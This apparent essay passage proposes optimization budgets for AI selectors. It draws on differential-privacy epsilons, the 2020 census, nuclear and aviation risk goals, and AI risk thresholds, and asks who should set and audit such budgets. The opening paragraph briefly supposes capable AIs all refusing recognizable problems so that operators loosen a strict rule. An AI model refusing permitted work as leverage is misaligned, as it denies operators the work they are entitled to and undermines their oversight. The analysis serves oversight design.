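Fischer suggests giving the same request to several different AIs and comparing the results. If one finds an answer under the strict rule and another reports that none exists, the operator has reason to distrust the second and no reason to loosen the rule. He points out that this fails if all sufficiently capable AIs adopt the same strategy, such as refusing every problem of a recognizable kind. An operator can avoid rewarding refusals by returning to the existing controls after a failure and leaving the cap unchanged until the next review. If the task still needs more selection then, reviewers can try other remedies,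 such as a lower target, before they consider using more of the tolerance.

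## What can be learned from how privacy budgets are set?

Statisticians use a budget of almost the same mathematical form as an optimization budget when they publish figures about people. It is part of **differential privacy**, a method of adding random noise to results so that no result depends much on any one person's data. The US Census Bureau adopted such a budget in 2008 for a product called OnTheMap, and later set one for the whole 2020 census.

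### Epsilon as a ratio cap

Suppose researchers ask people whether they have ever evaded tax. Each respondent privately flips a coin and answers truthfully if it lands heads. If it lands tails, they flip again and say yes for heads and no for tails. Someone who evaded tax says yes 75 percent of the time, and someone who didn't says yes 25 percent of the time. No single answer proves whether that person evaded tax, but researchers can still estimate the share of evaders from the share of yes answers.

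The parameter ε (epsilon) measures how much an answer can reveal. In the definition that Abowd, Ashmead and colleagues (2022), in *The 2020 Census Disclosure Avoidance System TopDown Algorithm*, use, x and x′ are any two datasets that differ in one person's record. A method of publishing results satisfies ε-differential privacy if, for every set of results E,

Pr(result in E, given x) ≤ e^ε · Pr(result in E, given x′).

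In the survey, one person is at most three times as likely as another to answer yes, so e^ε is 3 and ε is about 1.10.

A budget of b bits caps a probability ratio at 2ᵇ, and a privacy budget of ε caps it at e^ε, so b = ε/ln 2, or about 1.44 · ε. The grid operator's ratio cap of 100 equals 6.64 bits, or an ε of 4.61.

Differential privacy also prevents any result from becoming more than e^ε times *less* likely, because x and x′ can swap places. A ratio cap on selection limits only increases in probability. A quantilizer gives most outputs a probability of zero, so no finite ε bounds its changes in both directions.

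Many systems use a weaker definition that adds a small number δ (delta) to the right side of the inequality. Abowd and colleagues show why δ must be very small. Publishing one complete record at random from a dataset of N people satisfies this definition with ε = 0 and δ = 1/N, but it exposes someone every time. For the grid operator, δ would add directly to the harm rate. A selector that samples from the base distribution 999 times in 1,000 and otherwise returns a harmful program has an ε of almost zero and a δ of about 0.001.

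### Adding up privacy loss

Each published result reveals a little more about the data. Under basic composition, the epsilons add up, so 100 results with an ε of 0.1 each have a total ε of 10. Bits of selection add up over decisions in the same way.

Advanced composition gives a lower total in return for a small δ. Over k results, the total is at most

ε · √(2k · ln(1/δ)) + k · ε · (e^ε − 1).

For 100 results, each with an ε of 0.1, and a δ of one in a million, advanced composition bounds the total ε at 6.3, while basic composition gives 10. For 10,000 results, each with an ε of 0.01, and the same δ, the advanced bound is still about 6.3, while basic composition gives 100. The advanced bound is lower because some results point towards the truth about a person and others point away from it, so much of the privacy loss cancels.

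A quantilizer does not get this benefit. Nearly every output it returns has become exactly 1/q times as likely, so no decreases offset the increases. The operator could get the benefit by also limiting how much less likely selection can make any output. Dividing the 6.64-bit budget for the whole period evenly among a million decisions allowed a ratio of only 1.0000046 per decision. Advanced composition, with half of the 1 percent tolerance set aside for δ, allows about 1.0009. That is about 200 times as much selection per decision, but it would raise the share of programs that save enough money from 7 percent to at most 7.007 percent.

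These theorems assume that the analyst fixes every ε in advance. In practice, an analyst may look at the first few answers before deciding how much to spend on the next. Rogers, Roth and colleagues (2016), in *Privacy Odometers and Filters*, introduced two tools for this case:

- A **filter** is a stopping rule for an analyst with a fixed total budget. If the budget is 1 and the analyst has spent 0.6, the filter allows a query that costs 0.4 and refuses one that costs 0.5.
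- An **odometer** has no fixed total. It reports an upper limit on the loss so far, and the limit has to be valid whenever the analyst chooses to stop.

Tracking privacy loss as it accumulates, with an odometer, is harder than enforcing a budget set in advance, with a filter, because the analyst may stop in response to the answers. Rogers and colleagues found filters that match the ordinary composition theorems up to constant factors, while their odometer is sometimes slightly worse. *DDUO* (2021), which describes a tool for tracking privacy loss in running programs, reports that choosing each ε along the way does not worsen the bound on total privacy loss under basic composition.

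The earlier rule for adjusting the operator's cap is a filter, with the tolerated harm D as its total budget. Because the rule uses simple addition, the operator can change the cap in response to events without using any extra budget to do so.

### Methods for choosing epsilon

None of this accounting determines how large ε should be. In *Differential Privacy*, Hsu, Gaboardi and colleagues (2014) proposed an economic method for choosing it, which balances an analyst's interest in accuracy against the interests of a person deciding whether to take part in a study.

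Taking part in a study with privacy budget ε can multiply the probability of any bad consequence, such as a higher insurance premium, by at most e^ε. If such consequences would cost a person E on average without taking part, taking part adds at most (e^ε − 1) · E to that cost. The researchers have to pay the person at least that much in compensation.

If E is £20 and the study pays £10, e^ε can be at most 1.5, so ε can be at most 0.41. Suppose the analyst also needs a count of people with some illness to be within 10 of the truth 95 percent of the time. With a standard type of noise, this requires an ε of at least 0.30, so any value from 0.30 to 0.41 will do. But if E is £40, the upper limit falls to 0.22, and the study has to either pay about £14 or accept errors of up to 13 people.

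Like t/s ≤ D/(Tp), this compares a limit set by harm with a requirement set by the task. Both also require an estimate of a base level of harm, which here is E.

Other methods use only one of the two constraints. *Differential Privacy: An Estimation Theory-Based Method for Choosing Epsilon* (2015) calculates ε from the widest margin of error the user can accept and the confidence required. This gives the 0.30 in the example but not the 0.41.

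*An Economic Analysis of Privacy Protection and Statistical Accuracy as Social Choices* (Abowd and Schmutte, 2018) treats choosing ε as a decision for a whole society. Everyone can use published statistics, and the same ε applies to everyone in the data, so individual bargains won't produce a sensible value. *A Statistical Overview on Data Privacy* (2020) describes their solution as a social planner's problem. The planner would raise ε until a little more accuracy is worth no more to society than the privacy lost to get it. Like the net-benefit calculation for quantilizers, this requires measuring accuracy and privacy on one scale.

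In practice, privacy budgets have been set less systematically. *On Heuristic Models, Assumptions, and Parameters* (2022) recounts how the Census Bureau chose ε for an earlier product. A practitioner drew graphs of accuracy against privacy loss, and the resulting value was far higher than the inventors of differential privacy had envisioned. According to the paper, most theory about choosing ε covers values up to 1, which leaves little guidance for anyone who needs a larger one.

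In March 2025, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and colleagues, 2025). The guidelines address the difficulty buyers have in judging a software vendor's claim that nobody could identify the people in a database. They arrange the relevant factors in a pyramid with ε near the top. The protection ε gives depends on the layers below, such as correct software and secure storage of the raw data. An optimization budget depends on similar safeguards, since a cap of 100 does little to limit optimization if the selector has a bug or the operator reruns it without counting.

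### The 2020 US census

The census determines how many seats each state has in the House of Representatives, where voting district boundaries fall, and how the government distributes at least $675 billion a year. The law requires the Census Bureau to keep individual answers confidential. From 1990 to 2010 the Bureau protected them by swapping some households' records between places and kept the details secret. By 2020 it believed that modern computers could reconstruct individual records from tables protected this way.

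Its replacement, the TopDown Algorithm, adds noise to counts at every level, from the nation and the states down to single census blocks. It then turns the noisy counts into a consistent set of records, in which all counts are non-negative whole numbers. The budget determines how much noise each count gets.

The Data Stewardship Executive Policy Committee chose the values. The Census Bureau's *Modernizing Privacy Protections for the 2020 Census* (2021) described the committee as "composed of senior career executives". The last two columns of the table convert each total into the units of an optimization budget.

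| Release | ε for people | ε for housing | Total ε | Ratio e^ε | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 test | – | – | 0.25 | 1.3 | 0.4 |
| October 2019 and May 2020 demonstrations | 4 | 2 | 6 | 400 | 8.7 |
| September and November 2020 demonstrations | 4 | 0.5 | 4.5 | 90 | 6.5 |
| April 2021 demonstration | 10.3 | 1.9 | 12.2 | 200,000 | 17.6 |
| Final redistricting data, June 2021 | 17.14 | 2.47 | 19.61 | 330 million | 28.3 |

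The rise was partly intentional. The Census Bureau warned that the 2018 test data might not be accurate enough for any other use. It also kept the budget for the 2020 demonstrations low and nearly constant, so that users could see the effect of improvements to the algorithm. Users complained that errors in the November 2020 data were still unacceptable. The Bureau replied in its *New DAS Phase* newsletter that the fixed budget was to blame, and it promised not to hold future results to that budget.

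From then on, according to Abowd and colleagues, the committee's instructions were generally to find the smallest budget that reached a given accuracy. Analysts usually do the reverse and look for the greatest accuracy that a given budget allows. The main target was that, in at least 95 percent of areas with at least 500 people, the largest racial or ethnic group's share of the population had to be within five percentage points of its share in the original count.

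Census Bureau staff searched for settings over about five months, using 2010 census data. They couldn't tune the algorithm on the 2020 data because the chosen settings would have revealed something about the answers. The Bureau's *New Demonstration Data Will Feature Higher Privacy-loss Budget* (2021) reported more than 600 runs. At the resulting ε of 12.2, noise changed a county's population by an average of 5 people, while ordinary census errors made it uncertain by about 960. For a single block, noise changed the population by an average of 3 people, while census errors made it uncertain by 6.

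This met the redistricting target, but the Census Bureau raised the budget again within two months. Users of the April data wanted better figures on race and ethnicity, on towns and census tracts, and on how many homes were occupied. When it announced the final settings, the Bureau said it had met each of these requests partly by adding to the budget (Census Bureau, 2021). It addressed complaints about tribal areas by changing how the algorithm grouped places, and complaints about bias by changing how it processed the noisy counts. It refused a request for nearly perfect block data, which it said would make a working privacy system impossible. The Bureau published detailed accuracy figures for the final settings only after the decision, when users asked for them, in its *Disclosure Avoidance System Production Parameters Metrics*.

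For the next set of tables, on age, families and housing, the Census Bureau again allocated more privacy budget in response to comments. Settings already fixed for the redistricting data limited some improvements, such as better age figures for people in institutions.

### Criticism from both sides

Alabama and other plaintiffs sued the Department of Commerce, which oversees the Bureau. The Bureau first announced the April budget in a court declaration. Many data users thought the noise made the figures less trustworthy.

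Others could fairly question how much privacy the final budget guaranteed. If an attacker thinks a guess about a person has a one in a million chance of being right, a ratio of 330 million would allow the published data to raise that chance to 99.7 percent. This is the worst case, in which every table contributes to the same inference. The Bureau spread the budget over many counts, so each one reveals much less. But *Census TopDown* (2022), a study of the algorithm's effect on redistricting, called the algorithm's overall privacy guarantees "poorly understood".

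The Bureau published each state's population without noise, along with the number of housing units in each block and the number and type of occupied institutions. Abowd and colleagues describe this as equivalent to an infinite privacy loss for those figures, but they do not count it in the total.

Even the published total depends on how it is measured. The final system used a version of differential privacy whose parameter, ρ (rho), was 2.63. This corresponds to an ε of 19.61 at a δ of 10⁻¹⁰, but Abowd and colleagues warn that any single pair of ε and δ values gives a very incomplete picture. Adding the epsilons for people and housing also slightly overstates the total. For the April settings, the sum is 12.2, while a joint conversion gives 11.14. Because ρ is an upper limit on KL divergence in nats, the final budget is 28.3 bits when measured by ε but at most 3.8 bits when measured by ρ.

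### The 2026 ban on noise

On June 4, 2026, the Department of Commerce ended the argument about the right amount of noise by banning noise in everything the Census Bureau and the Bureau of Economic Analysis publish. Under its order, *Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (2026), the two agencies should instead make data coarser, for example by rounding or by grouping ages into ranges. They may withhold figures as a last resort.

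The order took effect immediately, without public comment. Georgetown CCF's *Change to Census Data Processing Methods Threatens Health Policy Research* (2026) objects that the order overrides the agencies' technical experts, which the centre believes has never happened before. The Census Bureau's *Understanding the New Disclosure Avoidance Policy* (2026) explains that the ban also covers record swapping and synthetic data. Data already published will not change, and the large annual American Community Survey will switch over gradually by 2029. The Bureau plans to release demonstration data for the 2030 census in mid-2027.

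Desfontaines argues in *Banning noise will be a disaster for statistical data products* that a ban on noise wouldn't remove the trade-off between privacy and accuracy. The ban would probably mean less detail about small places and groups. Beth Jarosz, a data expert quoted in Michigan Public's *A Trump push to cut 'statistical noise' could mean less data* (2026), worries about the effect on neighbourhood figures and rural communities.

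The ban also removes the budget. If an agency rounds counts to the nearest ten, 14 becomes 10 and 15 becomes 20, so one person's record can change the published figure with certainty. The probability ratio is then infinite, and no finite ε describes the method. Hart (2026), in *Accuracy, Access, and Confidentiality*, reports on a public session with the Bureau's leaders in August and lists the replacement for formal privacy accounting as an open question.

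At that session, the Bureau's Michael Hawes called the balance between accuracy and confidentiality "inherently a policy decision". Hart, who heads the Data Foundation, a nonprofit that promotes the use of data in policymaking, argued that Bureau staff had long presented the choice of ε as a technical matter when it was a decision about acceptable risk. His criticism has some merit, though Abowd and colleagues did write that setting such values is, or should be, the job of policymakers. The order is explicitly a policy, but it includes no measure of the accepted risk.

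### Company practice and a public register

Companies have had even less to guide them. For *Differential Privacy in Practice: Expose your Epsilons!* (2019), Dwork, one of the inventors of differential privacy, Kohli and Mulligan interviewed practitioners and found no clear consensus on how to choose ε or make the other main decisions. They proposed a public register in which organizations would record the values they use and how they apply them.

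OpenDP, an open-source privacy project based at Harvard, now runs the register and names the 2019 paper as its inspiration. Nanayakkara, Ghazi and Vadhan developed the format for entries and an interactive interface in *Practitioners’ Perspectives on a Differential Privacy Deployment Registry* (2025). NIST has joined the effort and published Altman, Ayalde and colleagues' *A Community-Driven Differential Privacy Deployment Registry* (2025) as a draft for comment. The register is meant to let practitioners see each other's choices and work out good practice from them. OpenDP's *Launching the Differential Privacy Deployments Registry* lists the privacy parameters, the security of the underlying data and the "privacy unit" among the choices that matter.

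A budget's meaning depends on its unit. An ε of 1 might cover everything a person ever does with an app, or only what they do in one day. If it covers one day, basic composition allows a total ε of 365 over a year. The operator's cap of 100 per minute differs in the same way from a cap of 100 for the full period.

### Where the comparison breaks down

A statistical agency adds noise from a known distribution, so it can prove its ε before it looks at any data. Some AI selectors are nearly as convenient, because the ratio caps of best-of-n and quantilizers hold for any base distribution. But if a developer has trained the selection into a model, the largest ratio could belong to an output that nobody has sampled, so comparing probabilities for the outputs in a test can miss it. An auditor should therefore treat the budget of such a model as an estimate.

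The two guarantees also limit different things. Differential privacy limits how much a person's data can add to what an attacker already knows, whatever that is. With an ε of 1, Alice's data can raise an attacker's estimate of the chance that she has some illness from 1 percent to at most 2.7 percent, or from 50 percent to at most 73 percent. The agency doesn't need to know the attacker's starting estimate, because it promises only to limit the factor by which the odds can change.

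The grid operator has to promise a final level of harm. A ratio cap of 100 is acceptable at a base harm rate p of 10⁻¹⁰ and useless at 10⁻². The operator cannot derive p from a theorem about ratios, and experience with ε does not help estimate it. So the operator cannot copy any value of ε into an optimization budget. An ε of 19.61 would allow a ratio of 330 million, which for the operator's million decisions is safe only if p is below about 3 × 10⁻¹⁷.

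Another difference from privacy budgets is that an operator who allows zero bits of selection still faces the whole risk of the base distribution, whereas results published with an ε of zero reveal nothing about any individual.

One technical idea does seem worth borrowing. The census parameter ρ is stricter than a plain KL limit, because it also caps averages that give more weight to the largest ratios. If a selector met the same condition relative to its base distribution, it would follow that selection could raise a harm rate from p to at most

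exp( −( √ln(1/p) − √ρ )² ).

If p is 10⁻¹⁰ and the tolerated rate is 10⁻⁸ per decision, ρ could be up to 0.26 nats, or 0.37 bits, whereas a plain KL limit had to be 5.2 × 10⁻⁸ bits. Limiting ρ could help developers who use a KL penalty with unbounded scores, where no ratio cap exists. If the scores follow a bell curve, ideal reweighting within this limit could raise the average score by about 0.7 standard deviations. The limit is no improvement for a quantilizer, because its ρ equals the logarithm of its ratio cap.

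### Publishing, full accounting and upward drift

Publishing the budget is the easiest practice to carry over. The Census Bureau could release its code and settings because the privacy guarantee doesn't depend on keeping them secret. A ratio cap can also be published, because an adversary who knows r can do no more than the worst case already allows. A useful entry in a register of optimization budgets would have to give the measure, the unit, the base distribution, the number of decisions and the evidence for p.

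It would help if someone other than the operator kept the register. 404 Media reported that several pages about differential privacy disappeared from the Census Bureau's website after the 2026 order. Most of the pages have since returned, and volunteers archived the Bureau's working papers in the meantime.

Counting everything against the budget is harder. Some census figures, for example, were published without noise. The corresponding gaps for an AI system would be selection that nobody records as such, including a verifier's rejections, an engineer's choice among candidates or a second search after the first one fails. An operator should also plan for every use at the start because, as with the later census tables, any budget used on the first product is no longer available for the next.

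The most serious risk may be that budgets drift upward. Going from 0.25 to 19.61 adds 28 bits. The first values were for testing, so it would be unfair to call all of this erosion, but the last increase, from 12.2 to 19.61, added 10.7 bits after the data had already met the redistricting target. Data users could measure the errors that noise caused and complain about them in detail, but nobody could identify a person whose answers the extra budget had exposed. The grid operator would face the same imbalance, because the savings would be visible every day while a blackout would be rare and might never happen.

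The census search also started from accuracy targets, so each new request was a reason to raise ε. An operator can avoid this by recording D/(Tp) before anyone measures how much selection the task needs. Any later increase then requires new evidence that p is lower, a plan to make fewer decisions, or an openly stated choice to tolerate more harm.

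## Who should set the budget?

The formula D/(Tp) gives a cap only after someone has chosen the tolerated harm, counted the decisions and estimated the base harm rate. Setting and enforcing a budget involves four tasks, which call for different kinds of authority:

- Choosing D is a value judgement. No experiment can show whether a 1 percent chance of blacking out a neighbouring region is acceptable.
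- Estimating p and the performance curve is technical work. Two competent people with the same data should reach similar answers, even if they disagree about which risks are worth taking.
- Deciding the required performance is up to the user. The grid operator knows how much a program has to save to be worth running.
- Checking compliance takes independence and access to the records of every search.

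Nuclear regulators made a similar distinction between value judgments and technical questions decades ago. In 1980, an expert committee advising the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) proposed numerical safety goals for reactors. The NRC's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy* (2025), a history of these goals, calls the choice of criteria "predominantly social and political" and treats estimating risk as a separate, technical task. For a 1981 workshop, the NRC also listed questions of "social impact and value judgment" separately from questions about data and methods.

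### Changing the budget without changing the tolerance

Anyone who controls the estimate of p or the count T can raise the cap while D stays at 1 percent. In every case in the table, the true base harm rate is 10⁻¹⁰ and the operator makes a million decisions.

| What changes | p used | T used | Ratio cap | Bits | Actual limit on overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10⁻¹⁰ | 10⁶ | 100 | 6.64 | 1% |
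| The estimate of p is ten times too low | 10⁻¹¹ | 10⁶ | 1,000 | 9.97 | 10% |
| Ten short periods each get their own 1% | 10⁻¹⁰ | 10⁵ | 1,000 | 9.97 | 10% |
| Both | 10⁻¹¹ | 10⁵ | 10,000 | 13.29 | 100% |

All of this can happen without dishonesty. Two defensible methods of estimating a rare harm can easily give results that differ by a factor of ten, and an operator may have good administrative reasons to renew its approval every ten weeks.

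The definition of harm matters in the same way. US rules for rocket launches used to set a separate limit of 30 in a million for each of the risks from explosive debris, toxic release and blast. The regulator later replaced them with one limit of 100 in a million for all three combined (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, 2024). This kept the total about the same. But if the grid operator's single tolerance of 1 percent became three tolerances of 1 percent each, for blackouts, damaged equipment and injured workers, the total permitted risk would triple.

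Koessler and colleagues argue that fixing the acceptable risk in advance stops a company from deciding in hindsight that whatever risk it found is acceptable. They also warn that it gives the company a reason to produce a low estimate. They suggest having regulators check the estimates, bringing in outside assessors, or having a different assessor estimate each step of an accident. Dividing the steps among assessors makes it harder for anyone to manipulate the overall estimate, but assessors who each see only one step can miss a cause that affects several. In the earlier fault-tree example, a cold spell made a blackout 10,000 times as likely as the separate estimates implied.

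### Safety goals for nuclear power

The NRC took seven years to settle its goals. Its advisory committee recommended numerical goals in May 1979, shortly after the accident at Three Mile Island, and proposed trial figures in October 1980. Most of the figures paired an upper limit that no plant should exceed with a lower level to aim for. For delayed cancer deaths, the committee compared nuclear power with coal. It estimated that pollution from a coal plant kills between 10 and 200 people for every 10 billion kilowatt-hours, and proposed a limit of 10 deaths and a goal of fewer than 2 for a nuclear plant producing the same amount of electricity.

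Industry had its own proposals. The Atomic Industrial Forum, a trade group, suggested limiting the yearly risk of death for the most exposed person to 1 in 100,000. Chauncey Starr of the Electric Power Research Institute proposed an upper bound of 1 in 10,000 and a design target of 1 in 100 million.

The NRC held two workshops with people from industry, universities and public interest groups, published a draft for comment in 1982, and tried out a revised version for two years. The commissioners agreed in June 1986 under their retiring chairman, Nunzio Palladino. His successor, Lando Zech, signed the final policy that August. Commissioners James Asselstine, Frederick Bernthal and Thomas Roberts concurred, although Asselstine and Bernthal added separate views.

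The policy begins with a goal that anyone can debate, which is that people should bear "no significant additional risk to life and health" from a nuclear plant. It then adds a numerical goal that, for an average person living within a mile of the plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should be at most 0.1 percent of the risk from all other accidents. If other accidents kill 5 in 10,000 people a year, this allows 5 in 10 million. A similar goal covers cancer deaths within ten miles.

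Engineers can work back from such goals to limits on the reactor. In 1987, the advisory committee proposed that a large release of radioactive material should happen less than once in a million reactor-years, that the core should melt less than once in 10,000 reactor-years, and that fewer than one melt in ten should lead to a large release. The last two limits together allow ten times as many large releases as the first, so a plant could meet both and still exceed the first. Anyone who translates a public tolerance into technical limits has to check that a plant meeting those limits would also stay within the tolerance.

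An optimization budget could follow the same order, with a public body choosing D and engineers deriving the ratio cap. It would also share a limitation of the policy, whose 1983 version left out sabotage because the NRC had no basis for measuring the risk. A published tolerance may therefore cover fewer harms than the public assumes, just as p covers only the harms that tests could reveal.

### One in a billion in aviation

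The best-known figure in aviation safety, a limit of one in a billion per flight hour for each kind of catastrophic failure, depends on an assumption about how many kinds there are. When Britain's aviation authority certified Concorde, it put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and attributed roughly a tenth of them to faulty systems. Such faults should therefore cause a severe accident less than once in ten million hours. Checking the combined rate of all possible faults against this limit was impractical, so the authority assumed that an aircraft has at most 100 kinds of catastrophic failure and allowed each a hundredth of the total, or one in a billion per flight hour.

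The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) adopted the figure in 1982 and keeps it in *System Design and Analysis* (2024). The British authority assumed that an aircraft had 100 kinds of catastrophic failure. If a modern aircraft had 500, all exactly at the limit, the total would be five times what the authority intended. The assumed 100 has the same role as T in the budget formula.

The FAA doesn't rely on the number alone. Its binding regulation, revised in *System Safety Assessments* (2024), requires that catastrophic failures be "extremely improbable" and that no single failure cause one. The one-in-a-billion figure appears only in the guidance. Under that guidance, meeting the figure isn't enough if experience shows that the failure can happen, but a result three times too high can still count as "on the order of" one in a billion. In an optimization budget, a factor of three corresponds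 to 1.58 bits.

The regulator sets the standard, the manufacturer analyses its own aircraft and justifies its assumptions and data, and the regulator decides whether the case is convincing. Where a manufacturer can't validate an important assumption, the FAA asks for extra caution in the analysis or the design. An operator with weak evidence for p should also be more cautious.

These precedents are more useful for deciding how to set a budget than for choosing its size, because they vary so much that someone who wants a particular budget can probably find a precedent for it. Most regulators appear to have copied their limits from other industries or countries, according to Koessler and colleagues, and many allow a one-in-a-million yearly risk of death for an individual. But for accidents that kill 1,000 people, accepted frequencies range from one in a million to one in 100 billion a year,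 a difference of 16.6 bits. Limits differ even for the same technology. The forum post *Upper Bounds on Tolerable Risk* lists a limit on reactor core damage of one in 10,000 years for the United States and Japan, and one in 100,000 years for France, Russia, Finland and Canada.

### Thresholds for AI

Koessler and colleagues distinguish three kinds of threshold in AI policy:

- A compute threshold is an amount of calculation used in training. The EU's AI Act, for example, applies extra duties to general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations.
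- A capability threshold describes something a model can do, such as help with acquiring a biological weapon, that calls for stronger safeguards.
- A risk threshold states how likely a given harm may be, as D does.

"Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI" (2024) found that companies used capability thresholds but appeared to have no clear limits on the likelihood and severity of harm. It recommended that companies define risk thresholds and use them to help set capability thresholds, but rely mainly on capability thresholds for decisions until risk estimates improve.

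Safety frameworks, which describe the tests and safeguards that developers plan to use as their models become more capable, have since become common. *Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) reports that at least 12 companies had one, more than twice as many as a year earlier. Companies that sign the EU's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI are expected to write criteria for acceptable risk and to proceed with a model only if its risks meet them. The developer therefore makes the first choice of how much risk to tolerate, and also estimates the risk.

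These three kinds of threshold help decide when a model needs more safeguards or whether a company may release it. They don't limit selection or divergence from a base distribution, so an operator could comply with all of them and still search a million control programs for the one that saves the most.

A risk threshold could supply D, but the cap would still depend on p. Koessler and colleagues advise that, while estimates are unreliable, thresholds should inform decisions but not determine them, and they would let a company weigh other considerations, such as large benefits. This flexibility is reasonable for deciding whether to release a useful model, but riskier for setting an optimization budget, because if p is in doubt, the cap may already be too high. Other considerations should therefore be allowed to lower the cap but not raise it.

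### Who is best placed for each task?

Developers know the most about the system. If training made some outputs far more likely, perhaps only the developer has the versions of the model from before and after training and can measure the change. But developers profit from what selection produces, so a low estimate of p is in their interest.

A deployer, such as the grid operator, knows how many decisions it will make and what a good result is worth. Starr argued that a nuclear company's interest in protecting its own plant may often demand more safety than the public would. That argument is plausible for a control program that destroys the operator's own transformers, but not for one that causes a blackout in a neighboring area. Starr made a similar exception and wanted the NRC to set design criteria for systems that protect the public but not the plant.

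Koessler and colleagues call regulators "the most legitimate actors to define risk thresholds". Regulators can also compel companies to hand over data. Their main weakness is expertise, since checking a company's estimate may require making their own. Companies understand their models and how people use them, while governments know more about society's vulnerabilities and about people who might misuse AI. Regulators can also be slow, and a developer may replace its model many times in the seven years that the NRC needed.

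An insurer loses money if its estimate of p is too low and loses customers if the estimate is too high, so it has a better incentive to estimate p accurately than most of the others. If the operator claims a 1 percent risk and every insurer quotes a price that implies 10 percent, the regulator should ask why. However, insurers pay only up to a limit. A 1981 proposal from the company General Atomic put the upper limit of insurability at about $300 million for accidents expected once in 100,000 reactor-years. Suppose a policy pays at most £300 million for a blackout that costs £10 billion. At a risk of 1 percent, the insurer expects to pay £3 million, so the premium reflects only 3 percent of the full expected loss of £100 million.

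Independent evaluators don't benefit directly from a higher cap and can compare many companies. But they depend on those companies for access, and their technical skill gives them no special authority over D. An evaluator who can see how many outputs a system drew, including those it discarded, could check whether an operator stayed within its cap.

The people who would suffer the harm have the strongest claim to a say in D, since anyone else would be taking risks on their behalf. But they usually can't judge an estimate of p, and they may not know that they are affected. For example, residents across the border have little reason to follow how a foreign grid operator chooses its software.

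No candidate is suited to all four tasks. The following division gives each one the work for which its weakness matters least.

| Task | Who should decide | Who should check |
|---|---|---|
| Tolerated harm D and the harms it covers | The regulator, with the people who would bear the harm | Legislators and courts |
| Number of decisions T and what counts as one | The regulator sets the rule and the operator keeps count | An independent evaluator |
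| Base harm rate p and the performance curve | An independent evaluator, using data from the developer and operator | A second evaluator or an insurer |
| Required performance | The operator | No one, as long as it can't raise the cap |
| Compliance | An independent evaluator reports and the regulator acts | The public, through published results |

This would be excessive for a system whose worst failure is a flickering light. The operator of such a system could reasonably do everything itself and publish the figures.

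### Deliberation and bargaining

Ammann's thesis for ARIA calls for research on two approaches a regulator could use to include the people affected. One is a process in which diverse groups deliberate over acceptable risks. The other is a mathematical bargaining solution that combines their preferences, even when information about those preferences is incomplete. The goal is to produce specifications close to what the affected public "would endorse on reflection".

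The thesis doesn't specify a bargaining method. A standard one is the Nash bargaining solution, the agreement that maximizes the product of the parties' gains over having no agreement. If the parties can pay each other and value money equally, the solution is to choose the option with the largest total gain and split that gain evenly.

Suppose the operator already uses single draws from the base distribution and wants to add selection. Each bit would save its customers £20 million over the million decisions. A blackout would cost the neighbours £10 billion, so with T · p at 10⁻⁴, each unit added to the ratio cap raises their expected loss by up to £1 million. The total gain in millions of pounds is then at least

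20 · log₂ r − (r − 1).

The total gain is largest at r = 20/ln 2, or about 29, which is 4.85 bits. The customers save £97 million and the neighbours' expected loss rises by about £28 million, for a total gain of £69 million. To split this gain evenly, the operator pays the neighbours about £62 million. At this r, the tolerance is 0.29 percent, less than a third of the 1 percent in the running example. Without a payment, the neighbours would have no reason to accept any selection.

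Bargaining over D still requires a reliable estimate of p. If the true rate were ten times as high, the neighbours would have accepted £62 million for an added expected loss of up to £280 million. The method also assumes that money can compensate for the harm, which is not true if people die. Deliberation can handle this objection better, since participants can refuse to put a price on a harm and set a limit instead. But it is slower, and the result may depend on who takes part and how the organizers present very small probabilities.

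Dalrymple gave an example of such a limit in an online discussion of the framework he developed with colleagues. A commenter worried that a very cautious AI might lock the world into whatever path did least harm. Dalrymple replied that this would restrict outcomes far more than is necessary to meet "a reasonable risk threshold (e.g. 1 catastrophic event per millennium)". He didn't derive the figure.

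The grid operator's million decisions take about 1.9 years, so one catastrophe per millennium corresponds to a D of about 0.19 percent. The cap is then 19, or 4.25 bits. A tolerance of 1 percent over the same period would mean one catastrophe every 190 years.

The commenter answered that most ways of avoiding what the specification defines as a catastrophe might still be highly undesirable, because the specification doesn't include everything we care about. An optimization budget is meant for the harms that the specification omits. If the limit of one catastrophe per millennium covers every kind, specified and omitted harms have to share it. An even split would halve the operator's cap to 9.5, or 3.25 bits.

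Whoever sets the limit also has to state how many systems it covers. If a thousand systems each cause one catastrophe per thousand years, together they will cause one a year on average.

### When many operators each use the full tolerance

Suppose several grid operators run systems like the one in the running example, each with a tolerance of 1 percent. The second column of the table shows the chance of at least one blackout if every operator uses its full tolerance and the blackouts are independent. The last two columns show what each operator could have if they split a single 1 percent tolerance equally.

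| Operators | Chance of at least one blackout | Cap under a shared limit | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 100 | 6.64 |
| 10 | 9.6% | 10 | 3.32 |
| 50 | 39.5% | 2 | 1 |
| 100 | 63.4% | 1 | 0 |
| 200 | 86.6% | 0.5 | −1 |

If N operators share a limit, each operator's budget falls by log₂ N bits. With more than 100 operators, the guarantee fails even if none of them does any selection.

Aviation doesn't solve this problem. The FAA intends "extremely improbable" to mean that a failure should never happen on any aircraft the rule covers. But it can only judge one application at a time, so in practice each manufacturer has to show that the failure won't happen on its own type of aircraft. The total risk can therefore grow with the number of types.

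There is a good argument for letting the total risk grow with the number of operators. Fifty operators may bring fifty times the savings, and people who accept a certain risk for a certain benefit might accept more of both. This argument works for harms that society can absorb repeatedly, such as local equipment failures, but it fails if society can't tolerate the harm even once or if the same people bear every operator's risk. A region that borders ten grids faces ten times the risk of a region that borders one, even if most of the savings go elsewhere.

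Operators that use the same AI model also need a shared limit on how much damage can happen at once, because their separate tolerances would not account for simultaneous failures. If all fifty systems rely on the same omission and fail in the same cold spell, the chance of at least one blackout may stay close to 1 percent, but fifty regions could lose power together.

Without a shared limit, each company can treat the others' behaviour as a reason to take more risk. Koessler and colleagues describe how this could happen if regulators count only the risk that a new system adds to the existing level. If that level includes the risk from systems that competitors are expected to release, every company may act recklessly in part because it expects the others to.

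Equal shares are the simplest way to divide a common tolerance, but they waste some of it on operators that gain little from selection. The regulator could let operators trade their shares. They should trade risk, r · T · p, rather than bits, because a bit is more dangerous for a system with a higher p. Even then, an operator that underestimates p would get the most selection for its money, so trading makes independent estimates more important.

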